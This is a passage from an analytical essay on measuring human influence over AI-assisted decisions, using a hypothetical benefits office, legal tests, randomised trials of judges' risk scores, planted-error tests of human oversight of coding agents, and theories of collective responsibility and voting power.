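
The result also depends on how an employer divides the criteria. Suppose the benefits office adopted the same rule and gave 40% of the weight to the model's score, 30% to documents and 30% to an interview. The rule would apply because the score would outweigh each of the other criteria. If the supplier split the score into two scores worth 20% each, neither would outweigh the documents or the interview. This is again the problem of choosing variables, and here the party the rule regulates chooses them.

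California's privacy regulations on automated decision-making technology took effect in January 2026, and businesses that already use it for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The rules apply when a business uses a tool's output to make such a decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must:

- know how to interpret and use the output;
- review and analyse the output and any other relevant information;
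- have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

Authority corresponds to the interventional effect of the caseworker's decision, while the other requirements resemble the knowledge needed for tracing and the attention needed for vigilance. An earlier draft of the California rules also covered tools whose output was a key factor in a human's decision, but the state's privacy agency dropped that provision. A California business can therefore let a tool dominate its decisions without triggering the rules, as long as someone actually analyses each case.

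The table applies each test to the benefits office by analogy, because New York's law covers only employment decisions and California's rules cover only businesses.

| Test | Closest formal measure | Slip and rubber-stamp variants | Agreeing variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 22, read literally | Effect of the caseworker's decision | Human | Human |
| SCHUFA, read as a frequency | How often refusal follows a recommendation to refuse | Automated | Automated |
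| SCHUFA, read causally | Effect of the recommendation | Automated | Human |
| UK Act of 2025 | Effect of the recommendation, with vigilance | Probably automated | Human |
| New York City | Shapley share, using weights alone | Automated | Human |
| California | Effect of the caseworker's decision, with vigilance | Automated | Human |

The literal and frequency readings are the easiest to apply, because an auditor needs only the office's procedures or its log. But under both, the careful caseworker and the rubber-stamping one get the same result. Every other test requires the auditor to find out how the caseworker handles the file before signing the decision.

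## Estimating human influence from records, trials and indicators

The benefits office can count its caseworker's overrides without collecting new data, because its log already holds every recommendation and decision. But the count is zero in both the rubber-stamp and the agreeing variants, and the slip variant's 50 overrides are all accidents. The override rate measures how often her decisions differed from the recommendations. It doesn't show what she would have decided without the recommendations, or whether she or the machine was right.

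Override rates can also change for reasons unrelated to how carefully people check. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) studied American judges who decide whether defendants go free before trial. Just before an election, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow an algorithm's recommendation to detain high-risk defendants. Their behavior returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct by the defendants they released hardly changed.

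The override rate is more informative when the tool changes but the cases stay the same. Suppose the manager moves the threshold so that the model marks 100 more eligible applicants for refusal. A caseworker who judges each case herself would override those recommendations, while one who accepts whatever the model recommends would not. *Risk Assessment as Policy* describes a similar change in US immigration detention, where a risk tool stopped recommending release in June 2017. Officers became only slightly more likely to override a recommendation to detain, and supervisors became more likely to overrule officers who chose release. This suggests that the tool was driving many of the decisions, although a change in detention policy could also have influenced the officers.

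### Planted errors

An auditor can measure vigilance directly by planting wrong recommendations and counting how many the reviewer catches. The AI company Anthropic commissioned a large test of this kind for Claude Code, its programming agent. By default, the agent used to ask the user's permission before running a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. This could be because users are inattentive or because nearly all the commands are safe.

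In the test, 1,053 paid testers worked on a coding task, and at some point the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers who reached 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest all along, which could explain some of the drop.

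Anthropic published the result to argue for replacing the requests with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so they may have been less careful than real users. Anthropic also does not report how many safe commands the testers refused, which an auditor would need to know.

When asked for approval, Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans but 3% of its individual commands. A single override rate covering both would hide this difference.

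At the benefits office, planting errors in 50 files would add about a day's work at the caseworker's normal pace. If she caught 30 of them, her estimated vigilance would be 60%, plus or minus 14 percentage points. With 200 files, the margin would fall to 7 points. Someone would have to intercept the letters so that no real applicant lost money. The caseworker might read more carefully if she knew about the test, which would bias the estimate but improve her decisions.

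*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* recommends such tests, but a reply to it points out that they mostly cover failures the tester already expects. They also miss institutional failures. For example, a reviewer may spot an error but keep quiet for fear of liability, or the office may take too long to act on her report.

### Showing or withholding the recommendation

Planted errors measure how often a reviewer resists bad advice. Researchers can measure how much ordinary advice changes decisions by showing it in randomly chosen cases and withholding it in the rest. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) used this method in Dane County, Wisconsin, in the first real-world randomised trial of risk scores with judges.

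Shortly after an arrest, a judge in Dane County either releases the person on a *signature bond* (a promise to return to court) or requires a cash deposit. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) uses age and criminal history to score the risk that the person will miss court or commit a new crime, and a second formula turns the scores into a recommendation. Court staff calculated the PSA for every case but gave it to the judge only if the case number was even.

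The interim data cover 1,891 first arrests. The table uses counts from *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024).

| | PSA withheld | PSA shown |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Signature bonds | 705 | 705 |
| Decisions that differed from the recommendation | 30.1% | 24.5% |
| Cash bail where the PSA recommended it | 43% | 52% |
| Cash bail where the PSA recommended a signature bond | 15% | 11% |

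The judge's decisions matched the PSA's recommendation in 75.5% of cases when the judge saw the PSA and 69.9% when the judge did not, so showing the recommendation raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points (with a standard error of 2.0). Someone with only the cases in which the judge saw the PSA might wrongly conclude that the tool largely determined the decisions.

The PSA changed the judge's decisions, even though the number of signature bonds was 705 in both groups. The judge imposed cash bail more often where the PSA recommended it and less often where it did not, and the two changes cancelled out.

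These counts also show how much Douer and Meyer's ResQu score can differ from causal influence. The simple formula gives the judge a score of 0.83 with the PSA and 0.91 without it. If the score measured only the tool's influence, it would be 1 without the PSA, because the judge never saw the recommendation. It is lower because the judge and the PSA respond to some of the same facts. An office that withheld some recommendations could use the score in those cases as a baseline.

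Measuring accuracy is harder because nobody can observe what a person given cash bail would have done on a signature bond. Ben-Michael and colleagues solve this by comparing the two groups. Because the assignment was effectively random, about the same proportion of each group would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond, and that unknown proportion cancels out when one group's error rate is subtracted from the other's. They found that showing the PSA did not significantly change the judge's error rate, and that following the PSA automatically would have led to more unnecessary cash bail.

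*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), the trial's final report, found a larger effect among riskier people. When someone scored 5 out of 6 for new crime, showing the judge the PSA cut the share of signature bonds from 58% to 45%. But it had no detectable effect on new crime, missed court dates or days in jail before trial. Danser and colleagues estimate that bail changes the behaviour of only about 5% of those arrested. The judge therefore fully controlled whether someone had to pay, but had little influence over whether that person committed another crime.

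*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar trial of 9,855 cases in Utah, where judges were much harsher than the PSA. Their decisions differed from its recommendation in 57.7% of cases when they did not see it and 51.7% when they did. This 6.0-point increase in agreement is almost the same as in Wisconsin, although the Utah judges overrode the recommendation twice as often. Override rates are therefore a poor guide to how much a recommendation influences people.

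Effects of this size are typical. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre (2026) reviews the evidence and concludes that AI aids have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. But an average can hide a stronger influence on borderline cases. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in only some cases. Recommendations to be lenient raised lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. Albright suggests that a recommendation changes the consequences of a decision for the judge, perhaps because she can point to it if the case goes wrong.

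Withholding a recommendation also changes the reviewer's job. A caseworker who usually copies the recommendation would have to read the file without one, so the trial would show what she can do rather than what she usually does. People who have seen hundreds of recommendations may also learn to predict the next one, so the algorithm may still influence their decisions when no recommendation is shown. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) offers guidance on designing trials in these conditions.

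### Swapping one recommendation for another

Another design always shows the reviewer a recommendation but varies its content. This comes closer to measuring the interventional effect (0.90 in the slip variant), which compares a recommendation to refuse with a recommendation to approve. Deliberately giving applicants worse scores would be unethical, so Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, used two models of similar accuracy that often disagreed.

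Two models scored 19,545 applicants to a selective American university from 1 to 10, and gave different scores to 73% of them. Admissions officers saw one of the two scores, chosen at random. Among applicants on whom the models disagreed, showing the higher score raised the chance of admission by only 0.42 percentage points, which is not distinguishable from zero. Applicants with higher displayed scores were more likely to get in, a correlation that could have been mistaken for influence without the random assignment.

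Lee and colleagues conclude that the officers' decisions barely depended on which score they saw. But the margin of error allows an effect of up to about 1 percentage point, which would be a quarter of an applicant's chances, since only about 4% of these applicants got in. The two scores were also usually close, so the trial provides little evidence about how officers would respond to a wildly wrong one.

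### Comparing people who receive similar cases

None of these trials shows whether a particular person's overrides help. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied this question in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, using data from a large mid-Atlantic city where defendants arrested at the same time and place get whichever bail judge is on shift. Because this assignment is close to random, differences between judges' results mostly reflect the judges rather than their cases.

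The study covers 37,855 cases and 62 judges. The judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain, or 18% overall. Angelova and colleagues evaluated these decisions in three steps:

1. Record the share of defendants each judge released, and how many of those missed court or were arrested again.
2. Find the risk score below which the algorithm would have released the same share.
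3. Estimate how many defendants below that score would have committed misconduct if all of them had gone free.

The third step is difficult because judges had detained some of those defendants. The researchers therefore looked at how defendants' misconduct varied between stricter and more lenient judges, and extrapolated to a judge who released everyone below the cutoff.

On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%, compared with following the algorithm at the same release rate. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and the rest did better. Nearly 70% of judges would have done better by choosing their overrides at random.

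The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the worse ones, and for similar-looking defendants, so ranking them by override rate would show almost nothing about their skill. The two groups of judges differed in how they used information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges attached more importance to mental health, drug use and financial resources, while the worse ones attached more to demographic factors such as race.

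The method assumes that judges care only about preventing misconduct at their chosen release rate, as the law there requires. A judge with other aims might look unskilled. The estimates for individual judges are also too imprecise to identify the top 10%, so a court could not use them to decide whose discretion to limit.

The algorithm outperformed most judges in this study, unlike the PSA in Wisconsin, which did worse than the judge. The two studies involved different tools, courts and comparisons. Ben-Michael and colleagues compared the judge's decisions with the PSA's recommendations, which were harsher. Angelova and colleagues set the algorithm's release rate to match each judge's, which removes any difference in severity and leaves only skill at predicting misconduct.

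Their data also suggest an easier way to estimate the effect of a recommendation. Release rates fell by nearly 14 percentage points where the algorithm's advice switched from release to detain. The benefits office could likewise compare applicants just above and just below the manager's threshold, who should be almost identical except for the recommendation. This comparison measures the effect only for borderline cases, and the office would have to check that nothing else changes at the threshold.

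### How people supervise AI agents

Courts record one decision per case, but an AI agent may take dozens of actions in an hour. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows that new Claude Code users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by their 750th session. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns in which users interrupt the agent also rises, from 5% to about 9%.

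Experienced users are therefore moving from approving each action (in the loop) to monitoring the agent and stepping in when needed (on the loop). Anthropic interprets the interruptions as a sign of active monitoring. They do show that someone was watching, but the number of interruptions is not the number of errors caught. About a third of them supply missing context or corrections, and another 17% happen because the agent is slow, stuck or doing too much.

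Users also influence decisions in advance, as the benefits manager does with his threshold. In June 2026, half of active users of the command-line version had written rules that automatically approve certain commands. In August, Anthropic made the automated check the default for most new sessions, so a later fall in manual approvals may reflect the company's choice more than its users' preferences.

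Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) tries to measure who makes the decisions. A model read the transcripts of about 400,000 sessions, listed the meaningful decisions in each and attributed them to the user or Claude. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, and about 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the work.

This measure comes closer to capturing human influence than an approval rate does, but it counts decisions without weighing their consequences. One choice about which customer records to delete could matter more than 50 choices of file name. Attributing a decision to the user also doesn't establish that the user caused the result. If the user always picks the agent's first suggestion, the transcript may show the user deciding, even though a different suggestion would have changed the result.

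All of these figures come from one company and mostly concern programmers, who can test the agent's work more easily than a caseworker can check a refusal.

### Indicators for whole sectors

"Gradual Disempowerment", a 2025 paper by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, argues that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they depend on human participation. If AI replaces that participation, these systems could gradually stop serving people, even without a sudden takeover. The paper calls for ways to measure human influence in each system and to track how a loss in one affects the others.

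Existing indicators mostly measure AI's presence. *Tracking AI Influence*, a public dashboard, gathers economic, cultural and social indicators of AI's growing role, along with related news. AI developers also publish data on its use. According to Anthropic's report on expertise, the share of projects on the code-hosting site GitHub with signs of agent activity more than doubled between late 2025 and June 2026, and the estimated value of the average Claude Code session rose by 27% in about six months.

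*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* objects that such figures don't distinguish uses of AI that empower people from uses that disempower them. If everyone has AI write all their code, they may be getting more of what they want. Anthropic's data give this some support. The agent takes about 12 actions per instruction from an expert, compared with five for a novice, yet experts succeed more often. In sessions that produce code, people outside software jobs achieve verified success 29% of the time, not far below the 34% for people in software. Many of those outside software probably couldn't have written the code themselves.

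The post suggests several kinds of evidence that could help tell the two apart:

- **Interviews** with people who use AI in a given sector could show whether it helps them do what they want.
- **Predictability** could be a sign of power, since people who can't anticipate what a system will do have less control over it. But a passenger can predict a train's route perfectly without being able to change it.
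- **Self-reports** are cheap but can mislead, as the drivers' ratings did in George and colleagues' simulator study.
- **Planted errors** could reveal whether people in a sector still check what they approve.

The post also contrasts an artist who can make what she has in mind with one who prompts an AI and picks from the results. The second may have thousands of images to choose from and still not get the one she wanted. A commenter compares a piano with software that manipulates sound waves directly. The software can produce any sound, but most people can make far more of the music they want with a piano. In both examples, counting possible outputs would overstate a person's power.

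A trial could test this by asking people to state a goal, giving AI to a random half of them, and recording who reaches their goal. This would estimate the probabilities in Heitzig and Potham's measure of power. Researchers could later withdraw the AI to see whether its users had lost the ability to manage without it. Someone who reaches more goals with AI but fewer without it has gained power only while the supplier provides the tool on acceptable terms.

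### Which measures an office could estimate now

A single office can use most of the formal measures. The table gives rough estimates of the resources they would require at the benefits office, assuming that reading a file properly takes 20 minutes.

| Measure | What the office needs | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| ResQu score, measured | The log | Almost nothing |
| ResQu score, ideal operator | 200 files checked against the right answers | 67 hours for each person who checks |
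| Effect of the recommendation | 100 files with the recommendation withheld | 33 hours of the caseworker's time |
| Vigilance | 50 files with planted errors, and correct files for comparison | A day's normal work, plus intercepting the letters |
| Obedience | A copy of the software in which to test objections | Testers' time |
| Degree of responsibility | An agreed causal model of one case | An analyst's time, and possibly a dispute over the variables |
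| Empowerment | The office's procedures | Almost nothing |
| Heitzig and Potham's score | An agreed list of goals, and the results of planted errors | As for vigilance |

The measures that take the least work are also the least informative, because neither empowerment nor the measured ResQu score distinguishes a caseworker who rubber-stamps recommendations from one who agrees with them. Planting errors does distinguish them and takes about a day's work, so it probably gives the most information for the effort. Withholding 100 recommendations would estimate the change in agreement to within about 5 percentage points if agreement is near 95%, so it could miss effects as small as those in Wisconsin and Utah.

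Blameworthiness is harder to estimate because it depends on what each person believed when she acted. Staff can describe their beliefs afterwards, but they will know how the case turned out and may have a reason to protect themselves.

Influence over long-term outcomes takes much longer to measure than influence over decisions. Dane County randomised cases from mid-2017 to the end of 2019, followed people for two more years and received its final report in January 2024. An office that replaces its model every year could measure how the model affects its caseworkers' decisions, but it would have stopped using the model years before a trial as long as Dane County's produced results.

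## Why influence over single decisions does not add up to influence over an institution

Nearly all the measures that an office can afford concern one file at a time. A short argument seems to extend their results to the whole institution:

1. Humans have influence over each of the institution's decisions.
2. The institution's outcomes are made up of its decisions.
3. Therefore, humans have influence over the institution's outcomes.

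Both premises look true of the benefits office. The caseworker's decision has an effect of 1.00 on every applicant, and the month's total is the sum of the individual refusals. But we calculate her effect on one file by holding the other 999 decisions fixed, and in a real office those decisions may change when she changes one.

### Compensation

In the capped variant, a budget fixes refusals at 320 a month. Suppose the caseworker makes no slips and may pick which 320 applications to refuse. There are about 2^899 ways to choose 320 applications from 1,000, so her empowerment over *which* applicants are refused is 899 bits. Without the cap it would be 1,000 bits, one for each application. The cap reduces her empowerment over *how many* are refused to 0, from about 10 bits when any total from 0 to 1,000 is possible.

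The cap takes away all of her choice over the total but only a tenth of her choice over individual files, so an auditor who added up the bits file by file would report that she had kept 90% of her influence.

She can still choose which eligible people lose their money, and that choice matters a great deal to applicants. But if only 300 applicants are ineligible, at least 20 eligible people lose their money every month whatever she does.

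Compensation can also happen without a fixed cap. If the manager adjusts the threshold each month to keep spending on target, her extra approvals in January lead the model to mark more applicants for refusal in February. She therefore has almost no effect on the year's total, even though she changed January's.

### Dilution

Suppose there is no cap, and a newspaper asks who is responsible for the office refusing more than 300 applications. In the slip variant, the office refused 320. For any one refusal to be decisive, 19 others would first have to become approvals, bringing the total down to 301. Each refusal therefore has a degree of responsibility of 1/20 for the total exceeding 300, but of 1 for its own applicant's outcome.

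The low score comes from treating every decision as a separate variable. The modeller could instead use one variable for how the caseworker works, with "makes slips" and "follows every recommendation" among its values. Changing that variable brings refusals down to 300, so her way of working scores 1. In the capped variant, the same variable scores 0 if the modeller takes the cap as given.

Both figures are correct, because changing her habits would have changed the headline but reconsidering one file would not. But coarse variables easily get high scores. A variable covering the conduct of everyone in the office would score 1 for almost anything the office did, even though no single person could set it.

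The cutoff matters too. Each refusal scores 1 for "more than 319 refusals" and 1/320 for "at least one refusal".

### Choices made before any file arrives

The second premise leaves out what people settle in advance. The manager sets the threshold once a year and never opens a file. If the model marks *m* applications for refusal in the slip variant, the caseworker follows 95% of those marks and refuses 5% of the other applications by mistake. The office therefore refuses

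0.95*m* + 0.05(1,000 − *m*) = 50 + 0.9*m*

applications a month. That is 320 when *m* is 300, and 410 if he moves the threshold so that *m* is 400.

| Choice | Change in monthly refusals: slip variant | Change in monthly refusals: capped variant |
|---|---|---|
| The caseworker reverses one refusal | −1 | 0 |
| The caseworker stops making slips | −20 | 0 |
| The manager has the model mark 400 applications instead of 300 | +90 | 0 |
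| Whoever sets the budget raises the cap from 320 to 410 | no cap | +90 |

The manager's one choice adds 1,080 refusals a year. The caseworker signs 12,000 decisions a year, and if she stopped making slips, there would be 240 fewer refusals.

She could still influence the total slightly more than he could. She could produce any total from 0 (by refusing everyone) to 1,000 (by approving everyone), while he can only produce totals from 50 to 950 by changing the threshold. But she would have to break the rules to do that, whereas changing the threshold is part of his job.

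His effect also depends on how she works. If the 100 extra applicants are eligible, moving the threshold adds 100 refusals in the rubber-stamp variant and none in the agreeing variant, where she corrects every error. An auditor therefore cannot measure each person's influence separately and add the results.

### Many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson described the *problem of many hands* in 1980. Because many officials contribute to a government's decisions in many ways, it is hard even in principle to say who is morally responsible for the results. *Moral distance, AI, and the ethics of care* adds that people in such situations tend to play down the ethical implications of their own acts. Ibo van de Poel, Lambèr Royakkers and Sjoerd Zwart define the problem more narrowly in a book reviewed in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands*.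 They say it arises when a group can reasonably be held morally responsible but none of its members can.

Chin and colleagues describe a recent case in which sign-off failed. In May 2026, Starbucks Korea launched a "Tank Day" promotion on the anniversary of the 1980 Gwangju massacre, with a slogan that a generative AI tool had allegedly produced. Seven people took part in a four-stage approval process, and some signed without opening the attachments. Staff reportedly added the slogan later without submitting it for approval, so even a careful reader might not have caught it. After a public outcry and a boycott, the chief executive lost their job.

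Sometimes the rules alone leave nobody responsible for an outcome. In *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, Naumov and Tao (2025) count someone as responsible for an outcome if at some point she could have prevented it whatever the others did. Their example is an American missile that launches only if the president orders it and two officers turn their keys at the same moment. All three are responsible if the missile launches, but none is responsible if it stays in its silo after an enemy attack, because nobody alone could have guaranteed a launch.

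They prove that, when everyone knows all earlier moves, a yes-or-no procedure always leaves someone responsible if and only if it is an *elected dictatorship*, in which, however events unfold, one person at some point can settle the result either way. For example, a dean who may decide a question herself or pass it to a three-member committee is responsible even for what the committee decides, while the members, who vote by secret ballot, are not.

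Now suppose that four caseworkers each handle 250 of the benefits office's files at the same time. Each can decide every one of her own files either way. But no caseworker can ensure that the office refuses more than 300 applications, because she has only 250, and she can't prevent it, because the other three have 750. By Naumov and Tao's definition, nobody is responsible for the result, whether or not refusals exceed 300, even though the first premise holds for every file.

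That definition is demanding. If each caseworker refused 80 applications, any one of them could have brought the total down to 300 by refusing only 60. Each caseworker's month of work, treated as one variable, therefore has a degree of responsibility of 1. But to use that power deliberately, a caseworker would have to know what her colleagues were doing.

Changing the order of decisions has drawbacks too. *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (2026) uses the example of factories that pollute lakes, and concludes that having them all decide at once is probably the worst way to enforce individual responsibility. *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (2025) proves that if they decide in turn and each contributes meaningfully, more than one of them will sometimes unavoidably be responsible.

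### When everyone opposes the result

A group can even reach a decision that all its members oppose. The philosopher Philip Pettit bases an argument about responsibility on such a case, known as the *discursive dilemma*. Suppose the benefits office may penalise an applicant only if she made a false statement, made it knowingly and gained money by it. Three officers vote on whether each condition is met, and the office combines the majority answers to reach its decision.

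| | False statement? | Made knowingly? | Gained money? | Penalty? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First officer | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Second officer | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Third officer | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Pettit argues that no individual is responsible for such a result, because everyone opposed it. Braham and van Hees disagree in *Voids or Fragmentation*, because any officer could have blocked the penalty by voting "no" on a question where she believed the answer was "yes". For the same reason, each officer's degree of responsibility is 1. They call the absence of moral responsibility a *normative void*, because it arises only if voting against one's beliefs is wrong. If it is wrong, each officer has influence that she is not permitted to use. Collins, in *Collective Responsibility Gaps*, also treats the causal and moral responsibility of groups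 separately.

Braham and van Hees also describe *fragmentation*, in which people are responsible for different features of the same outcome. Suppose a hiring committee is tied between Ben, Alice and Charlie, and the chair's vote gives Ben the job. Ben and Alice work in the same field. The member who voted for Alice is therefore partly responsible for hiring someone from that field, but not for hiring a man. Braham and van Hees prove that a procedure with neither voids nor fragmentation must have a dictator, a person who can force any outcome.

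Responsibility is fragmented in the capped variant, because the caseworker is responsible for which applicants lose their money and whoever set the budget is responsible for how many do. Braham and van Hees would accept fragmentation to avoid voids, since people who are responsible for a harm have a reason to stop it happening again. They acknowledge that their theorem shows only that a void or fragmentation is possible, not that either is common, and that it counts every feature of an outcome as relevant, even a successful candidate's baldness.

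Some philosophers doubt that responsibility voids are a serious problem. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, think it is too quick to conclude that they are, and Szigeti, in *Are Individualist Accounts of Collective Responsibility Morally Deficient?*, argues that holding only individuals responsible leaves no deficit of responsibility. This dispute matters more for blame than for influence, because none of the four caseworkers can secure the office's total alone, whether or not anyone deserves blame for it.

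### Feedback

Even the first premise can become misleading over time, because the system can change what its overseers see, want and are able to do. Suppose the model wrongly marks 40 eligible self-employed applicants for refusal every month. In January, the caseworker objects to all 40. As she gets used to the recommendations, she objects to 10% fewer each month, so by the following January she objects to only about 11 (40 × 0.9¹²).

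She overturns every refusal she now thinks is wrong, but she misses 29 of the 40 that were wrong by January's standard. If the office retrains the model on her decisions, the model will also treat those 29 refusals as correct.

Chin and colleagues note that people experience such a drift as a change in their own authentic preferences. An auditor therefore could not detect it by asking the caseworker whether the decisions reflect her judgement. Repeating the same planted errors every few months would reveal it, but only if someone else had checked the right answers. Otherwise, the auditor could not tell whether she had drifted or learned something.

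People can also lose the ability to act on a different choice. Chin and colleagues cite an experiment in which people worked on fraction problems with an AI assistant, then lost it without warning. They then solved 57% of the test problems, compared with 73% for people who had never had the assistant. A calculation of what the caseworker would decide without the model may therefore assume skills she no longer has.

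Competition can remove alternatives too. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that companies with strict human oversight will probably lose out to rivals that hand more control to AI. Suppose the government hires the cheapest of ten firms to process applications. Reading an application takes 20 minutes, and signing it unread takes one. A firm that insists on reading every application loses the contract to a rival that signs them unread. Each firm can change its own policy, but no firm acting alone can change how the applications are handled. The government could change this by making careful reading a condition of the contract.

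Competition does not always favour automation. Chin and colleagues report that the payments company Klarna gave much of its customer service to an AI assistant, then committed to rehiring people after service got worse, especially in unusual cases. This kind of correction depends on people still doing some of the work better than AI, so it offers less protection as AI improves.

Kulveit and colleagues also doubt that governments will reliably correct this, because companies that profit from AI can use their wealth to influence policy and public opinion. People may also lose the influence that comes from being needed. The benefits office's staff could stop payments by going on strike, but they would lose that power if the office could run without them. A file-by-file audit would not record this power. Kulveit and colleagues therefore think that aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions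 is not enough. Their argument is a forecast, and how quickly competition erodes oversight is an empirical question.

### When a total can replace its parts

One way to address all these problems is to measure influence directly on variables that describe the institution, such as the threshold, the number of refusals and the average waiting time. This requires a causal model with those variables. *Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) defines when such a coarse model is a faithful *abstraction* of a detailed one.

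Let τ be a rule that summarises a detailed state, for instance by adding up refusals. Let ω be a rule that matches each allowed intervention in the detailed model with one in the coarse model. An auditor can predict the result of an intervention *i* in two ways:

- Make the intervention in the detailed model, then summarise the result.
- Summarise the background conditions *u*, then make the matching intervention in the coarse model.

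The central requirement is that both give the same answer for all background conditions and allowed interventions:

τ(detailed model under *u* and *i*) = coarse model under τ′(*u*) and ω(*i*),

where τ′ summarises the background conditions.

Beckers and Halpern give an example of 99 voters in three groups of 33, whose votes depend on two advertisements. If the campaign can only choose which advertisements to run, a coarser model can replace the individual votes with the three group totals. But fixing one voter's choice has no clear equivalent in that model, because it does not determine her group's total.

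They also warn against replacing variables with their sum if different combinations with the same sum lead to different outcomes. At the benefits office, the number of refusals is enough to predict spending if every claim is worth the same amount, but it can't predict successful appeals on its own, because 320 refusals could include 20 eligible applicants or 100. Coarse variables may also constrain one another. The office cannot refuse 60 self-employed people if it refuses only 50 people in total, so an auditor who treated those totals as independent would overstate the manager's options.

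Some loss of detail is unavoidable. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) notes that under any nontrivial abstraction, some detailed interventions have no high-level equivalent, and *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) holds that high-level models in science are generally only approximate. A model of the office's totals could show how much the manager matters without helping an applicant understand why she was refused.

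A total can also make the effect of an intervention ambiguous. Tsao, Muandet and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Aggregation*, show that the effect of changing a total generally depends on how its components change. The override rate is an example. Let *a* be the number of refusals that the caseworker turns into approvals, and *b* the number of approvals she turns into refusals. Then

overrides = *a* + *b*, and refusals = 300 − *a* + *b*.

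One more override lowers the number of refusals by 1 if it changes a refusal to an approval, and raises it by 1 if it changes an approval to a refusal. If extra overrides follow the present mix of 15 approvals to 35 refusals, each adds (35 − 15)/50 = 0.4 refusals on average. If a manager told her to double her override rate, the 50 extra overrides would therefore lead to 20 more refusals at the present mix, or 50 fewer if they were all approvals.

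Comparing offices raises a similar difficulty. *Causal Inference for Aggregated Treatment* (2025) warns that comparing totals can mix comparisons of unlike components. If one office overrides 5% of recommendations and another overrides 8%, the second may make more of one kind of override but fewer of another.

### Measuring influence on the institution

An institution-level measure also needs an agreed list of outcomes. For the benefits office, the list might include total refusals, wrongful refusals, spending and waiting times. Each person has a separate influence figure for each outcome, so who appears influential depends on the list. If the manager writes the list and includes only spending, an applicant's power to correct a mistake will not appear.

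Chin and colleagues' account of control supports this approach. They define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and they insist on asking *who* is in control and *at what level*. Losing control at a lower level need not mean losing it at a higher one. A shepherd with a sheepdog controls the flock without commanding each sheep. Likewise, a manager who samples decisions and corrects the threshold may control the office's error rate even though the caseworker signs everything without reading it. The reverse can also happen. A delivery driver who steals the goods controls the truck, but his company has lost control of the delivery.

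Aiming for a result that would happen anyway does not give someone control over it. If the cap holds refusals at 320, the caseworker does not control the total by aiming for 320. Whoever sets the cap does control it, as long as a different cap would change the number of refusals.

Some theorists deny that anyone controls an institution. Chin and colleagues discuss Watson and Brezovec, who argue that outsiders can only disturb a social system, which then responds according to its own logic. Chin and colleagues reply that someone who can reliably get what she wants by disturbing the system does control it, if imperfectly. Part of the dispute is therefore an empirical question about how reliably the intended outcomes follow.

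That evidence is slow to gather in one office, because a threshold that changes once a year gives only ten observations in a decade, during which the law, the economy and the model will also change. Setting different thresholds at random across 40 offices would give a better estimate within a year, though it would treat similar applicants differently. Compensation is easier to detect. If the caseworker's approvals vary from month to month but the total never does, the office should look for whatever is holding the total fixed.

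Both requirements are hardest to meet for humanity as a whole, which Chin and colleagues say has no defined centre of authority, explicit objectives or deliberately designed way of correcting its course. They suggest that the United Nations acted on humanity's behalf when it set its development goals. Those goals could serve as a list of outcomes, but measuring human influence over them would also require a causal model of how economies, states and cultures affect one another.

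## Measures built for groups: decisive coalitions and voting power

Using voting theory, we can measure power within a group without a causal model of everything the group affects. We start from the group's decision rule and work out whose agreement is enough to settle a question.

Suppose the benefits office sends appeals to a panel of three, which decides by majority. A *decisive coalition* is a group whose agreement settles the choice, whatever everyone else wants. Any two members of the panel form one, and so do all three. A decisive coalition is *minimal* if removing any one member would stop it from being decisive. The panel's minimal decisive coalitions are its three pairs.

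### Two indices of voting power

A member is *pivotal* if changing her vote alone would change the result. The *Penrose–Banzhaf index* is the share of all combinations of the others' votes in which she is pivotal. The other two panel members can vote in four ways, and her vote decides the result in the two where they disagree, so her index is 1/2.

The *Shapley–Shubik index* is the Shapley value applied to votes. If members join the "yes" side one at a time, a member's index is the fraction of all possible orders in which their joining turns a losing side into a winning one. On the panel, the second person to join always makes the side win, and each member comes second in a third of the orders, so each has an index of 1/3.

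Power need not be proportional to votes. Suppose a decision takes 51 votes out of 100, and an AI system holds just one of them:

| Member | Votes | Penrose–Banzhaf index | Shapley–Shubik index |
|---|---|---|---|
| First officer | 50 | 3/4 | 2/3 |
| Second officer | 49 | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| AI system | 1 | 1/4 | 1/6 |

The first officer needs one partner, and either will do. The AI's single vote is therefore worth as much as the second officer's 49.

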